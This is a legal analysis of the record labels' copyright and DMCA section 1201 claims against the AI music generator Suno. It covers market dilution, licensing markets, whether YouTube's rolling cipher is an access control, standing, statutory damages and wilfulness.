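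Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because one person can use an AI model to produce countless competing works with very little time or skill. According to the law firm Fross Zelnick, he accused Alsup of "brushing aside concerns" about the market. Chhabria is right that the speed and scale of AI make the economic effect different. But a large economic effect isn't always a legal harm. Under *Campbell*, a scathing parody may destroy demand for a song without infringing anyone's rights. Chhabria also had little precedent for dilution. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that he answered this objection with a policy argument about significant changes in technology, not an earlier case.

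### The government's two positions

The US Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of the third part of its study of copyright and AI. It wrote that the speed and scale of AI generation "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data, though it acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". It included diluted royalty pools among the possible harms, citing comments from Universal, which aren't independent evidence of harm to the company. Judges may find the Office's views persuasive but aren't bound by them.

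The US Department of Justice (2026) took the opposite position on 1 September, in a statement filed in the New York cases against OpenAI, and called Chhabria's approach "deeply flawed". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files statement of interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department argues that training a model and generating outputs are separate uses, so harm from outputs is irrelevant to whether training is fair. It also argues that the fourth factor doesn't cover competition from works that merely share a genre. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* adds that the department faulted Chhabria for focusing on economic harm instead of the public benefit of developing these models.

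The statement concerns written works, but both arguments would apply equally to songs. The statement isn't binding on any court, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* explains, and it is addressed to a judge other than Saylor.

The argument about separate uses is the weaker of the two, at least against the labels. Suno trained its model so that people could generate music with it, so a judge would find it hard to assess the effects of that training while ignoring the music. *ROSS* also makes a strict separation difficult, because the trial judge considered the competition between the finished product and Westlaw.

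*ROSS* doesn't establish the dilution theory, though, because it involved one product replacing another rather than thousands of new works crowding a genre. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices and that some law firms switched from one to the other.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided a fair use case on the basis of dilution. Law360's *IP Notebook* called the theory unsettled in the autumn, and it has mostly been argued in briefs and commentary. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues in the lyrics case against Anthropic that dilution isn't a harm copyright law recognises. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, goes further and calls the Copyright Office's version of the theory unconstitutional. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains the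 Authors Alliance's worry that courts would extend the theory beyond AI. If lawful competition can defeat fair use, a publisher might try the same argument against a scholar whose book draws readers away from the publisher's. On 3 December the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, joined the critics with *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026).

Suno expects the labels to rely on dilution. According to PayAuthors, Suno said in its motion to pause the second suit that the first may settle whether the labels' theory holds.

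### Do lost licence fees count?

Lost licence fees are harder to count as harm than they look. Suno could have paid and didn't, but every fair use lets somebody avoid paying. If a missed fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case, even in cases about quotations in book reviews. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* reports that Chhabria called the authors' claim "circular" for this reason. Alsup also refused to count the fees. IPWatchdog says he found the market too speculative, but he went further, writing that the Copyright Act wouldn't entitle the authors to that market even if it developed.

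Courts have an older way to avoid this circularity. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company that photocopied scientific articles for its researchers, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, so Texaco's failure to pay counted against it. The Copyright Alliance cites *Texaco* in its brief against OpenAI and argues that robust markets for AI training licences now exist.

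In music, the labels can point to Warner's deal with Suno and the deals with Udio, which Music Business Worldwide describes as one possible future for the industry. These deals show that AI companies will pay for major-label recordings. But the companies signed after the labels had sued them, so they were also paying to end or avoid a lawsuit. The deals also came after the copying at issue in the first suit against Suno, so the labels would have to argue that a market for licensing recordings to AI companies was already likely to develop in 2023.

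There is evidence from that time, though mainly for stock music. Meta released the music generator MusicGen in June 2023 and reported training it on about 20,000 hours of licensed music, including some 365,000 instrumental tracks from Pond5. Three months later Stability AI launched Stable Audio, trained on more than 800,000 audio files under an agreement with the stock library AudioSparx. A developer could therefore license enough music to build a working generator before Suno became well known. Neither agreement covered the kind of hit recordings that Universal and Sony own, and licenses for those might have cost much more.

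Even a real licensing market may not be enough to show market harm if the judge finds training transformative. *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) concerned a book that reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at small sizes to illustrate a history of the band. The publisher had tried to agree a price with the posters' owner, and had paid other owners for their images. The Second Circuit still held that an owner can't claim a transformative market simply by offering licences in it.

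The trial judge in *ROSS* counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, but he hadn't found the use transformative. The strength of the labels' claim for lost fees therefore depends largely on the first factor. The fees probably count if Saylor sees Suno's training as a way to make competing music, but they may not if he sees it as transformative analysis, even if the labels sign many deals.

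### How much AI music is there, and who listens to it?

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music uploads. In January 2025 it introduced software that detects fully AI-generated tracks from widely used generators, including Suno's and Udio's, and it has since announced how many it receives each day.

| Date of figure | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---:|---:|
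| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% |
| July 2026 | – | over 50% |

The labels cite the July figure in their second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

AI tracks account for only a small share of listening on Deezer. The company said in 2025 that they made up about 0.5% of streams, and in April 2026 it put the share at 1% to 3%. It classed about 85% of those streams as fraudulent, mostly because bots had played the songs to generate royalties. On those numbers, genuine streams of AI music would be less than 0.5% of all streams.

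The upload figures prove that supply has grown enormously, but growth in supply doesn't establish harm, because a song that nobody plays takes no money from anyone. The figures also cover songs from every generator, so they don't show how many came from Suno, and they exclude songs that musicians made partly with AI.

The listening figures are better evidence about harm, and they currently favour Suno. But Deezer excludes tracks it identifies as AI-generated from its recommendations and refuses to pay royalties for fraudulent streams. A service without those measures might have a much higher share of AI listening and lose more of its royalty pool to bots. The fourth factor also covers potential markets, so the labels can argue from the growth since 2025 without waiting for AI music to take a large share.

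Individual successes show that songs made with Suno can compete with human recordings. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, used Suno to make songs for a virtual singer called Xania Monet, and in November 2025 one of them entered a Billboard radio chart. It presumably took airtime from a song with a human singer. But one chart entry doesn't show how much the labels have lost, or whether any of the loss was on the 560 recordings in the first suit.

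The best-known estimate of lost income is a forecast that CISAC, an international federation of authors' societies, commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. Published in December 2024, it predicted that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, when AI music would bring in about 20% of traditional streaming services' revenue and about 60% of music libraries' revenue. In April 2026, AI music's share of listening on Deezer was still far below 20%. The forecast may still prove right, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI music, and CISAC represents the people who would lose the money.

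Suno can point to growth in the industry's total revenue. IFPI, the labels' international trade body, reported that worldwide revenue from recorded music grew by 4.8% in 2024, to $29.6 billion. That was Suno's first full year in business, so this growth is some evidence against an immediate collapse, but it can't show whether revenue would have grown faster without AI.

A better study would compare similar kinds of music before and after AI songs became common in one of them. If plays of human-made study music fell while plays of stadium rock didn't, that would be evidence of dilution, provided the researchers could rule out changes in taste. Streaming services have the necessary data, and the labels have much of it for their own recordings. Under Saylor's latest timetable, the first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and the deadline for summary judgment motions moves from 9 April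 to 22 June.

### What the leak adds on market harm

The leaked code can't show that Suno harmed anyone's market. It contains no sales figures, streaming data or measurements of what listeners did, and most of it dates from before the surge in AI uploads that Deezer recorded. But it may help the labels with two parts of the argument.

The leak's evidence about licensing is more useful. Meta licensed Pond5's tracks to train MusicGen at around the time Suno was collecting audio, and the leaked datasets contain about three times as much Pond5 audio as Meta used from all sources. If Suno didn't pay, it avoided a fee in a market that already had at least one large buyer. That would be good evidence for Pond5 and its contributors, but only indirect evidence for Universal and Sony, because it shows that developers would pay for training music, not that anyone was paying for hits in 2023.

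The code's searches for a cappella recordings suggest that Suno wanted its model to sing well. A generator that sings competes with pop records more directly than one that makes background instrumentals, so the labels could use the searches to argue that Suno intended its outputs to compete with recordings like theirs. But they can already use Suno's advertising to argue this, and intent to compete doesn't prove lost sales.

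The number of hours from each source is a poor guide to how much that source contributed. An hour of varied, well-recorded vocals might improve the model more than ten hours of piano pieces that sound alike. An expert could estimate the contribution of the labels' recordings by training otherwise identical models with and without them and asking listeners to compare the results. The leak could help identify which datasets to leave out, but the labels would need Suno's actual training files to run the test.

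## Whether downloading from YouTube broke an access control

Suno could win the fair use argument and still lose one of the labels' three claims. In two of them, the labels accuse Suno of copying recordings, with one claim covering recordings made before 1972 and the other covering the rest. In the third, they accuse it of circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher in breach of section 1201 of the Copyright Act, and fair use is probably not a defence to that. Suno argues that the cipher only hinders copying of music that YouTube already lets people hear, and that section 1201 doesn't prohibit circumventing that kind of measure.

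### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers two kinds of technical protection. An access control restricts who can reach a work, as when a website asks for a paying customer's password. A copy control hinders copying by people who already have access, as when a buyer can read an e-book but not duplicate it.

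The section also distinguishes between bypassing a protection and trafficking in tools for the purpose, which includes making, importing and supplying them:

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(1) | Not forbidden by section 1201 |
| Trafficking in tools to bypass it | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(2) | Forbidden by section 1201(b) |

The labels accuse Suno of using YT-DLP, not of supplying it to others, so they have to show that YouTube's cipher is an access control. If it is only a copy control, Suno may have infringed copyright by copying the recordings, but it didn't violate section 1201.

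Congress left that gap deliberately. Udio's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025), which comes from the law firm that also represents Suno, traces it to a dispute in the 1990s. The first bill, in 1995, banned only trafficking. The media company Viacom wanted Congress to ban bypassing anti-copying measures as well, and a coalition that included the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked for criminal penalties. Technology companies objected that some copying is lawful. Congress compromised by banning the act of circumvention only for access controls. The US Copyright Office explained in 1998 that Congress did this so people could keep making fair use of works. The RIAA's chief executive endorsed the compromise, though she said most of her industry wanted more.

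This history shows why Congress made the distinction, but it is less helpful for classifying a streaming service's cipher, because streaming was still new at the time.

Section 1201 defines circumventing a technological measure as descrambling a scrambled work, decrypting an encrypted one, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its normal operation, it requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get to the work.

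A measure can "effectively" control access even if it is easy to beat. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York judge rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to count, because the law would then protect only measures that nobody could get past. Udio has reserved a similar argument, that the rolling cipher is too weak to be effective, but the argument probably won't succeed.

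### Two addresses for one song

According to UMG Recordings' *Proposed Second Amended Complaint* (2026), every YouTube video has two addresses. Visitors see the address of the page, which contains the video player. The media file has its own address, which YouTube hides by scrambling it with a cipher that it changes from time to time. The labels say tools such as YT-DLP defeat this cipher and save the file permanently, whereas YouTube allows only streaming and, for paying subscribers, restricted downloads.

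The labels say in a single paragraph that the cipher controls access and that it prevents downloads and copying. Udio's lawyers quote the words about copying as proof that the cipher is a copy control. *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) records the labels' reply that one measure can control both access and copying. That is surely possible, since the encryption on a DVD stops an unlicensed machine from playing the film and thereby from copying it.

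The parties disagree more deeply about what access to a "work" means. Udio argues that a work is the creative expression itself, such as the performance on a recording, and not any particular file. Anyone can hear the recording on YouTube without a password, so on this view the public already has access to the work, no matter how well YouTube hides the file.

Suppose a library will read any book aloud to any visitor but keeps its shelves behind a locked door. Udio's reasoning implies that the lock doesn't control access to the books, since every visitor can hear every word. The record companies would say that hearing a book differs from getting hold of it. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports that the RIAA makes this argument in another case, accusing its opponent of confusing the right to watch a stream with the right to download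 a copy. The record companies can also point out that section 1201 covers measures that "control" access, and "control" is broader than "prevent".

Udio also relies on a 1998 House committee report, in which the committee wrote that the ban doesn't apply to what people do after they have "obtained authorized access to a copy of a work". The passage helps Udio less than it seems to, because somebody who streams a song, unlike the buyer of a disc, ordinarily gets no copy to keep. The labels can argue that Suno never had authorised access to a copy.

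YouTube's terms of service forbid downloading too, but a written rule isn't a technological measure, so breaking it isn't circumvention. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that the terms Suno published in August 2026 similarly prohibit its own customers from "recording or stream ripping" the songs it generates. That is embarrassing for Suno, but it doesn't affect what section 1201 means.

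### Saylor's order of 18 August 2026

Suno opposed the labels' request to add the circumvention claim, arguing that they were conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Saylor therefore had to decide whether adding the claim would be futile.

Neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit has interpreted this part of section 1201, so he drew three principles from decisions elsewhere.

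A measure can control access without keeping everyone out. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), film studios had encrypted their discs and given the keys to manufacturers of licensed players. VidAngel, which streamed films with the offensive scenes filtered out, used other software to decrypt and copy the discs. The Ninth Circuit rejected its argument that the encryption couldn't be an access control because anyone who buys a disc may watch it. It held that permission to decrypt a disc in a licensed player didn't give VidAngel permission to decrypt it in some other way.

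Second, a measure doesn't control access to a work if it blocks one way of reaching the work but leaves another open. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer company claimed that an electronic handshake between its printers and their toner cartridges controlled access to the program inside the printer. But anyone who owned a printer could read the program straight from its memory. The Sixth Circuit compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. The Fifth Circuit followed *Lexmark* in *Digital Data Systems v. Petrolink* (2020), where a USB device restricted access to a database of drilling measurements through one program, but ordinary database software could open the same data directly.

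Finally, a person who goes through an access control in the approved way doesn't circumvent it, even if they have no permission to do so. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), the defendant had logged in to a competitor's website with someone else's password. The court held that the defendant had bypassed permission, but not the password system.

Suno relied mainly on *Lexmark*. Its lawyers called YouTube "the paradigmatic online platform" for content that people can reach without circumventing anything, so free streaming was the unlocked front door. Saylor answered that what matters is how people reach the music, not whether they pay for it. The complaint doesn't explain how YouTube's player finds the file, but he thought it reasonable to infer that the player has to unscramble the hidden address. If so, the player is the only authorised way in, like a licensed DVD player, and there is no unlocked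 door. He added that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

That answers the point about price well, but it is less convincing about permission. The studios chose which manufacturers got the keys, while YouTube sends its player to practically any browser that requests it. Suno can fairly argue that a measure that lets everybody in doesn't control access much. The labels can reply that the statutory definition depends on whether access requires an authorised process, not on how many people may use that process.

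Another objection to Saylor's reading is that every streaming service does some processing between its servers and the listener. If any such step is enough to control access, most measures that stop people saving a stream would be access controls, and Congress's decision to leave copy controls out of the ban would have very little effect on streamed music. Saylor didn't have to address this objection in August, but he probably will at summary judgment.

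### The two facts he left open

Saylor wrote that he couldn't classify the cipher without knowing what technical steps take place when somebody watches a YouTube video in the ordinary way. He also said it wasn't clear how the download tools work. They might use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. His three principles suggest different results depending on the answers:

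| How YouTube's player reaches the file | How the download tool reaches it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Without going through the cipher | By any method | Suno wins, because the public has another way in |
| Through the cipher | By avoiding or disabling the cipher | The labels win |
| Through the cipher | Through the cipher, as the player does | Uncertain |

In the uncertain case, Suno would cite *I.M.S.* and argue that using the right key without permission isn't circumvention. The labels would cite *VidAngel* and argue that YouTube gives the key to its own player, and that Suno used different software. Saylor thought the two decisions were consistent because VidAngel never received a key. That distinction is hard to apply to a web player, which is a program running on the visitor's computer. On balance, Suno looks more like VidAngel because it replaced the authorised player with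 another program, while the defendant in *I.M.S.* used the ordinary login page.

The facts about YT-DLP should be easy to establish, because it is open source and both sides' experts can read its code. The facts about YouTube may take more work, since its owner, Google, isn't a party to the case. Suno (2026) says in its September answer that it doesn't know what YouTube intended in designing any particular technology. That shouldn't matter much, because the statutory definition concerns how a measure normally operates. But the labels had little time to gather evidence for the new claim, because fact discovery was due to close six weeks after Saylor allowed the claim.

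The labels' second suit also includes a circumvention claim. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) shows that Suno raises the same objections there, so a finding about how the cipher works could affect far more than the original 560 recordings.

### How other judges have ruled

Four months before Saylor's order, Hellerstein refused to dismiss the same claim against Udio, but he left more questions open than Saylor did. Udio had argued that YouTube's measures work differently from DVD encryption. Hellerstein said the complaint didn't describe them well enough for him to classify them or tell whether the difference mattered. He found that the complaint plausibly alleged circumvention and invited Udio to renew its arguments once the parties had gathered evidence.

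Saylor's ruling helps the labels more because he rejected Suno's reading of *VidAngel* and explained why *Lexmark* didn't apply on the facts alleged. If the labels prove that the player goes through the cipher, Suno will have to persuade him to change his mind about the law.

The ruling in the independent artists' case, *Justice v. Suno*, adds little support because Saylor issued it too. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor denies Suno's motion to dismiss except to state law claim* notes that he followed his earlier order. Loeb & Loeb also report that the court adopted the reasoning from the labels' case.

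Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* counted more than twenty similar lawsuits by May 2026 over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTubers, a California judge let a rolling-cipher claim proceed in January even though anyone could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026) criticised that decision in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, arguing that the DMCA is displacing the rest of copyright law for public content.

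Other technology companies have done no better than Suno at this stage:

- MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports an August ruling that Snap must face creators' claims over YouTube videos.
- ByteDance, which owns TikTok, lost a similar motion in early October. The judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
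- Apple must also defend a claim that it scraped videos to train its models (MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026)).
- In New York, a judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against the video company Runway, as Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports.

These rulings look strong for the copyright owners, but the judges ruled on the pleadings, before anyone had proved how YouTube works. No US court appears to have found, after weighing evidence, that an AI company broke section 1201 by downloading from YouTube. The labels' complaint cites *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2021), a case about two stream-ripping websites, but the man who ran them had stopped defending himself, so nobody tested the record companies' account of the technology.

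The closest decision on Suno's side is *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017). The plaintiff accused the defendants of getting past technical protections on streaming websites to download his works. A California judge dismissed the circumvention claim, holding that "access" should be read narrowly to exclude technologies that let people see or hear a work but restrict copying. The judge reasoned that Congress had no need to punish people for bypassing those technologies because unlawful copying was already infringement. Suno's argument is nearly the same. But *Hattler* is one trial judge's decision from the other side of the country, and more recent rulings have mostly reached the opposite result.

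### The appeal in Yout v. RIAA

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, has been considering a case about YouTube downloads for several years. Yout runs a website that lets people save the audio of YouTube videos. After the RIAA sent notices that led Google to remove links to the site, Yout sued in 2020 for a declaration that its service was legal.

A Connecticut judge dismissed the case in 2022. According to Chambers, he found an access control in YouTube's lack of a download button, its terms of service, and inferences about the steps a user must take to get a whole file. Yout and its supporters argue on appeal that a missing button isn't a technological measure. They have a point, since not offering a download is different from blocking one. The cipher that the labels describe in Suno's case is a better candidate for an access control because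 it is at least a technical process.

The Second Circuit heard argument in February 2024, when one judge spoke of the case's "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. Twenty months later, Suno and Udio filed the *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which formally supports neither side. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, so there is still no appellate decision on whether downloading from YouTube circumvents an access control.

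A Second Circuit ruling in Yout's case would bind Hellerstein in Udio's case, but Saylor would only have to consider it. The ruling might also leave open Suno's main question, which is whether YouTube's protection controls access or only copying. Yout offers a tool to the public, and section 1201 forbids trafficking in tools that bypass either kind of control. Udio argues that the district judge in Yout's case therefore didn't need to distinguish between them, and the Second Circuit could also avoid doing so.

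### Can fair use excuse circumvention?

The labels say that circumvention is a separate wrong, so it doesn't matter whether Suno's later use of the recordings was fair. The text of section 1201(c)(1) supports them, because it preserves defences "to copyright infringement, including fair use", and circumvention isn't infringement. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that this clause lets people break encryption to make fair use of a film. The court said fair use has never guaranteed anyone a copy by their preferred technique or in the original format.

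Congress also protected lawful uses by allowing the Librarian of Congress, every three years, to exempt particular groups from the ban on circumventing access controls. One exemption lets university researchers decrypt films and books for computer analysis. These exemptions would be largely unnecessary if fair use were automatically a defence. None of them covers a company that downloads music to build a commercial product.

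Even the defence lawyers have made little claim that fair use excuses circumvention. Udio calls section 1201 a prohibition "to which fair use is presumptively not a defense". Suno's fair use defence refers to copying and does not mention circumvention.

*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) is a better precedent for Suno. A maker of garage-door openers sued a competitor under section 1201 over its remote control, and the Federal Circuit held that circumvention is unlawful only if it has a reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright protects. If Saylor adopted that rule and also found Suno's copying fair, Suno could argue that it had bypassed the cipher without threatening any of those rights. But the *Chamberlain* court left open whether fair use is itself a defence to circumvention, and the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* that circumvention can be unlawful without a link to infringement.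 The First Circuit hasn't decided that second question.

Fair use helps Suno more as a guide to what the statute means. Congress let people bypass copy controls so that they could make fair use of works they were already allowed to see or hear. If YouTube's cipher is an access control, a teacher who downloads a clip to criticise it in class would violate section 1201 just as Suno did. For this reason, Udio calls the labels' claim "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine".

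The labels argue in *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025) that their reading doesn't eliminate fair use. That may be true, since the teacher could record the sound while YouTube's own player plays the clip, without touching the cipher. In principle Suno could have done the same. The two YouTube datasets in the leak hold about 266,000 hours of audio, which a thousand players running at once could play in about eleven days. Suno would still have broken YouTube's terms and needed fair use for the copies, but the labels would have had a much weaker circumvention claim.

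The labels would say that the method of copying matters so much because section 1201 is a law about methods. Their argument is stronger on the statute's wording alone.

### Who may sue over YouTube's cipher?

Suno also argues that the labels lack standing, the legal right to bring this claim. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury. Section 1203(a) separately allows only a "person injured" by circumvention to sue over it. Music Business Worldwide notes that neither objection appeared in Suno's original 2024 answer and that neither affects the labels' two infringement claims.

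Suno doesn't give reasons in its answer, but they are easy to guess. The cipher belongs to YouTube, which hasn't sued. Suno can argue that the labels lost nothing when it got past the cipher, and that any harm came from the copying, for which they already have other claims.

The labels can reply that section 1201 defines circumvention as acting without "the authority of the copyright owner", so Congress had copyright owners in mind as well as the companies that run the technology. The labels put their music on YouTube on the understanding that people would stream it there. If Suno took permanent copies, the labels lost control over the files and perhaps a fee for supplying them.

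Recent cases favour the labels. ByteDance's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) made the same two objections, and in October the judge found that the video creators had plausibly alleged harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case in which SerpApi allegedly got past SearchGuard, the system Google uses to protect its search pages, to extract snippets of Reddit posts. A judge allowed Reddit's access-control claims to proceed. Yet *dmca 1201*, from the technology site Techdirt, points out that Reddit owns neither SearchGuard nor the copyright in its users' posts. Universal and Sony are in a stronger position if they own the recordings.

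The labels could have more trouble proving circumvention for individual recordings. The claim covers only what Suno took from YouTube, and their fingerprint scan doesn't show where Suno got a file. Suno also contends that "one or more" of the plaintiffs lack standing. The labels may therefore need download records or file names that connect each title to YouTube.

### Testing the leaked facts

Suno had already told the labels most of what the leak shows about YouTube, and a dataset called "youtube_music" doesn't show whether the downloading bypassed YouTube's cipher.

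The way Suno organised its files could still help the labels. If Suno kept the YouTube and Deezer datasets separate in the training data that the labels' experts inspected, a fingerprint match in the YouTube dataset would tie that recording to YouTube. But the labels would then have trouble bringing a YouTube claim over a recording that turned up only in the Deezer dataset.

Bright Data's proxies probably aren't evidence of a second act of circumvention. A company can use proxies to stay under a website's limit on requests from one address, which only blocks addresses that send too many. Evading the limit breaks the website's rule, but the limit doesn't require visitors to supply a password or go through any authorised process before they can see a page.

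The closest ruling on this point concerns robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring those requests. He wrote that they control access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does (quoted in Chambers). Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) adds that Stein also found no circumvention, since OpenAI had merely disregarded an instruction.

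A rate limit is more than a sign because the website enforces it. The labels could also cite *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), where a California judge held that a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to prove they are human, can be an access control. Their claim would be stronger if YouTube tested each visitor and Suno used proxies to defeat the test. The ruling for Reddit on SearchGuard also supports the labels' argument. But Techdirt reports that in July another judge dismissed Google's own section 1201 suit against SerpApi, but allowed Google to refile it. The law on systems that keep out bots is unsettled. Chambers expects defendants to argue that section 1201 doesn't protect such systems because they guard whole websites, including pages with no copyrighted works.

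The published accounts don't show what the proxies got past, or whether YouTube had blocked Suno at all. A trafficking claim against Bright Data itself would probably also need evidence of how the company sold its proxies. Section 1201 covers tools that are designed primarily for circumvention, are marketed for it, or have only limited commercial use for anything else, and proxies have many other uses.

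Deezer could support a clearer access-control claim than YouTube. The public generally can't hear full tracks on Deezer without a subscription, so Suno couldn't argue that everyone already has access to them. But the claim would depend on how Suno got its Deezer audio, which the leak doesn't show.

If Suno saved the free 30-second previews, there may have been nothing to circumvent. If it logged in to a subscriber's account, *I.M.S.* suggests that the login was not a violation, even if Deezer's terms forbade what Suno did afterward. Saving full tracks might still have been a violation if Deezer scrambles its streams and Suno used its own software to unscramble them, which would be close to what VidAngel did when it decrypted discs. If Suno defeated the paywall without any account, the labels could prove circumvention without knowing how YouTube's player works. But their current claim covers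 only YouTube's measures, so they would have to ask Saylor for permission to amend their complaint again, after fact discovery was due to close.

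## How the leak bears on damages and settlement

The labels don't have to prove how much money Suno cost them. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act lets a copyright owner who wins an infringement case choose statutory damages instead of its actual losses and the infringer's profits. The law sets these damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

An owner gets one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. Damages therefore increase with the number of recordings in the case, not with the several copies Suno allegedly made of each one while developing its model.

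| Recordings | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 560 (first suit) | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| 60,202 (second suit) | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |

The $9 billion figure often cited in the press assumes the maximum award for every recording. Even the $84 million may be too high, because UMG and Sony Music wrote in May that the original list of 560 recordings included Warner's, and Warner has left the case.

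Either side can insist that a jury decide the amount of damages. The Supreme Court recognized that right in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), after a judge had ordered the owner of several TV stations to pay $8.8 million. A jury then awarded $31.7 million against him.

*Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* is probably the best guide to what a Massachusetts jury might do. In 2009 a Boston jury found that Joel Tenenbaum, a student, had wilfully infringed 30 recordings by downloading and sharing them, and awarded the record companies $22,500 for each. The First Circuit upheld the total of $675,000 in 2013. At that rate, damages would be $12.6 million in the first suit and $1.35 billion in the second. A jury might be harsher on a company that made money from the recordings, or more lenient because the law on AI training was new. An award can also be so disproportionate that it violates the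 Constitution's guarantee of due process, and Suno would surely make that argument against an award close to $9 billion.

### Could the leak help prove wilfulness?

The Copyright Act doesn't define "wilful". Courts generally ask whether the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the likelihood that it was. The labels have to prove wilfulness, and the question arises only if Suno loses on fair use.

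Suno can argue that it believed training was lawful, and that two federal judges later reached the same view about books in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Those rulings came too late to have influenced Suno in 2023, but they make it hard to call its belief reckless. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit rejected the fair use defence of a copy shop that sold photocopied course readings. It still set aside a finding of wilfulness, because the law was so unsettled that the shop's belief that its copying was fair use wasn't unreasonable.

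Suno would still need to support that belief with evidence of what its staff thought when they collected the audio. In August 2024, after the labels had sued, Shulman wrote in a blog post that learning is not infringing. Internal messages from 2023 would be more persuasive because they predate the lawsuits. If Suno says its lawyers approved the plan, it will probably have to disclose their advice.

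Of everything in the leak, the references to Bright Data's proxies look most like evidence that Suno knew it was doing something wrong. But websites restrict automated downloads for many reasons, so Suno could have expected YouTube to object and still believed that copyright law allowed the copying. A jury might not be very sympathetic to that distinction, but it matters legally because the labels have to prove that Suno wilfully infringed copyright, not that it wilfully evaded YouTube's limits.

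The dates in the code could be more useful than the proxies. In a letter of 25 April 2024, the labels told Suno to stop copying their recordings. The leaked code appears to come from 2023 and 2024, so some of the downloading may have happened after the letter. If the complete files show that it did, the labels would have good evidence that Suno knew about their objection and kept downloading anyway. The published descriptions aren't precise enough to tell whether it did.

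The labels also have evidence of wilfulness from outside the leak, such as the investor's remark about building the product without "constraints". *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels' second suit accuses Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music. If the labels can prove this, it would probably count for more than old download scripts, because Suno would have done it after two years of litigation.

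Suno has also pleaded innocent infringement, which allows a court to reduce the minimum to $200 a work if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing. Section 402(d) generally rules this out for recordings if the infringer had access to published copies with a copyright notice. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), the Fifth Circuit applied that rule to a woman who had downloaded songs as a teenager, even though her files had no notices, because the CDs sold in shops did. Suno's defence will probably fail for the same reason.

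### What could shrink the totals

A copyright owner can usually get statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing it. Suppose a label released a song in January 2023, Suno copied it in June and the label registered it in December. The label could still sue, but it would have to prove its actual losses or Suno's profits from that song, and either could be tiny for one recording among tens of millions.

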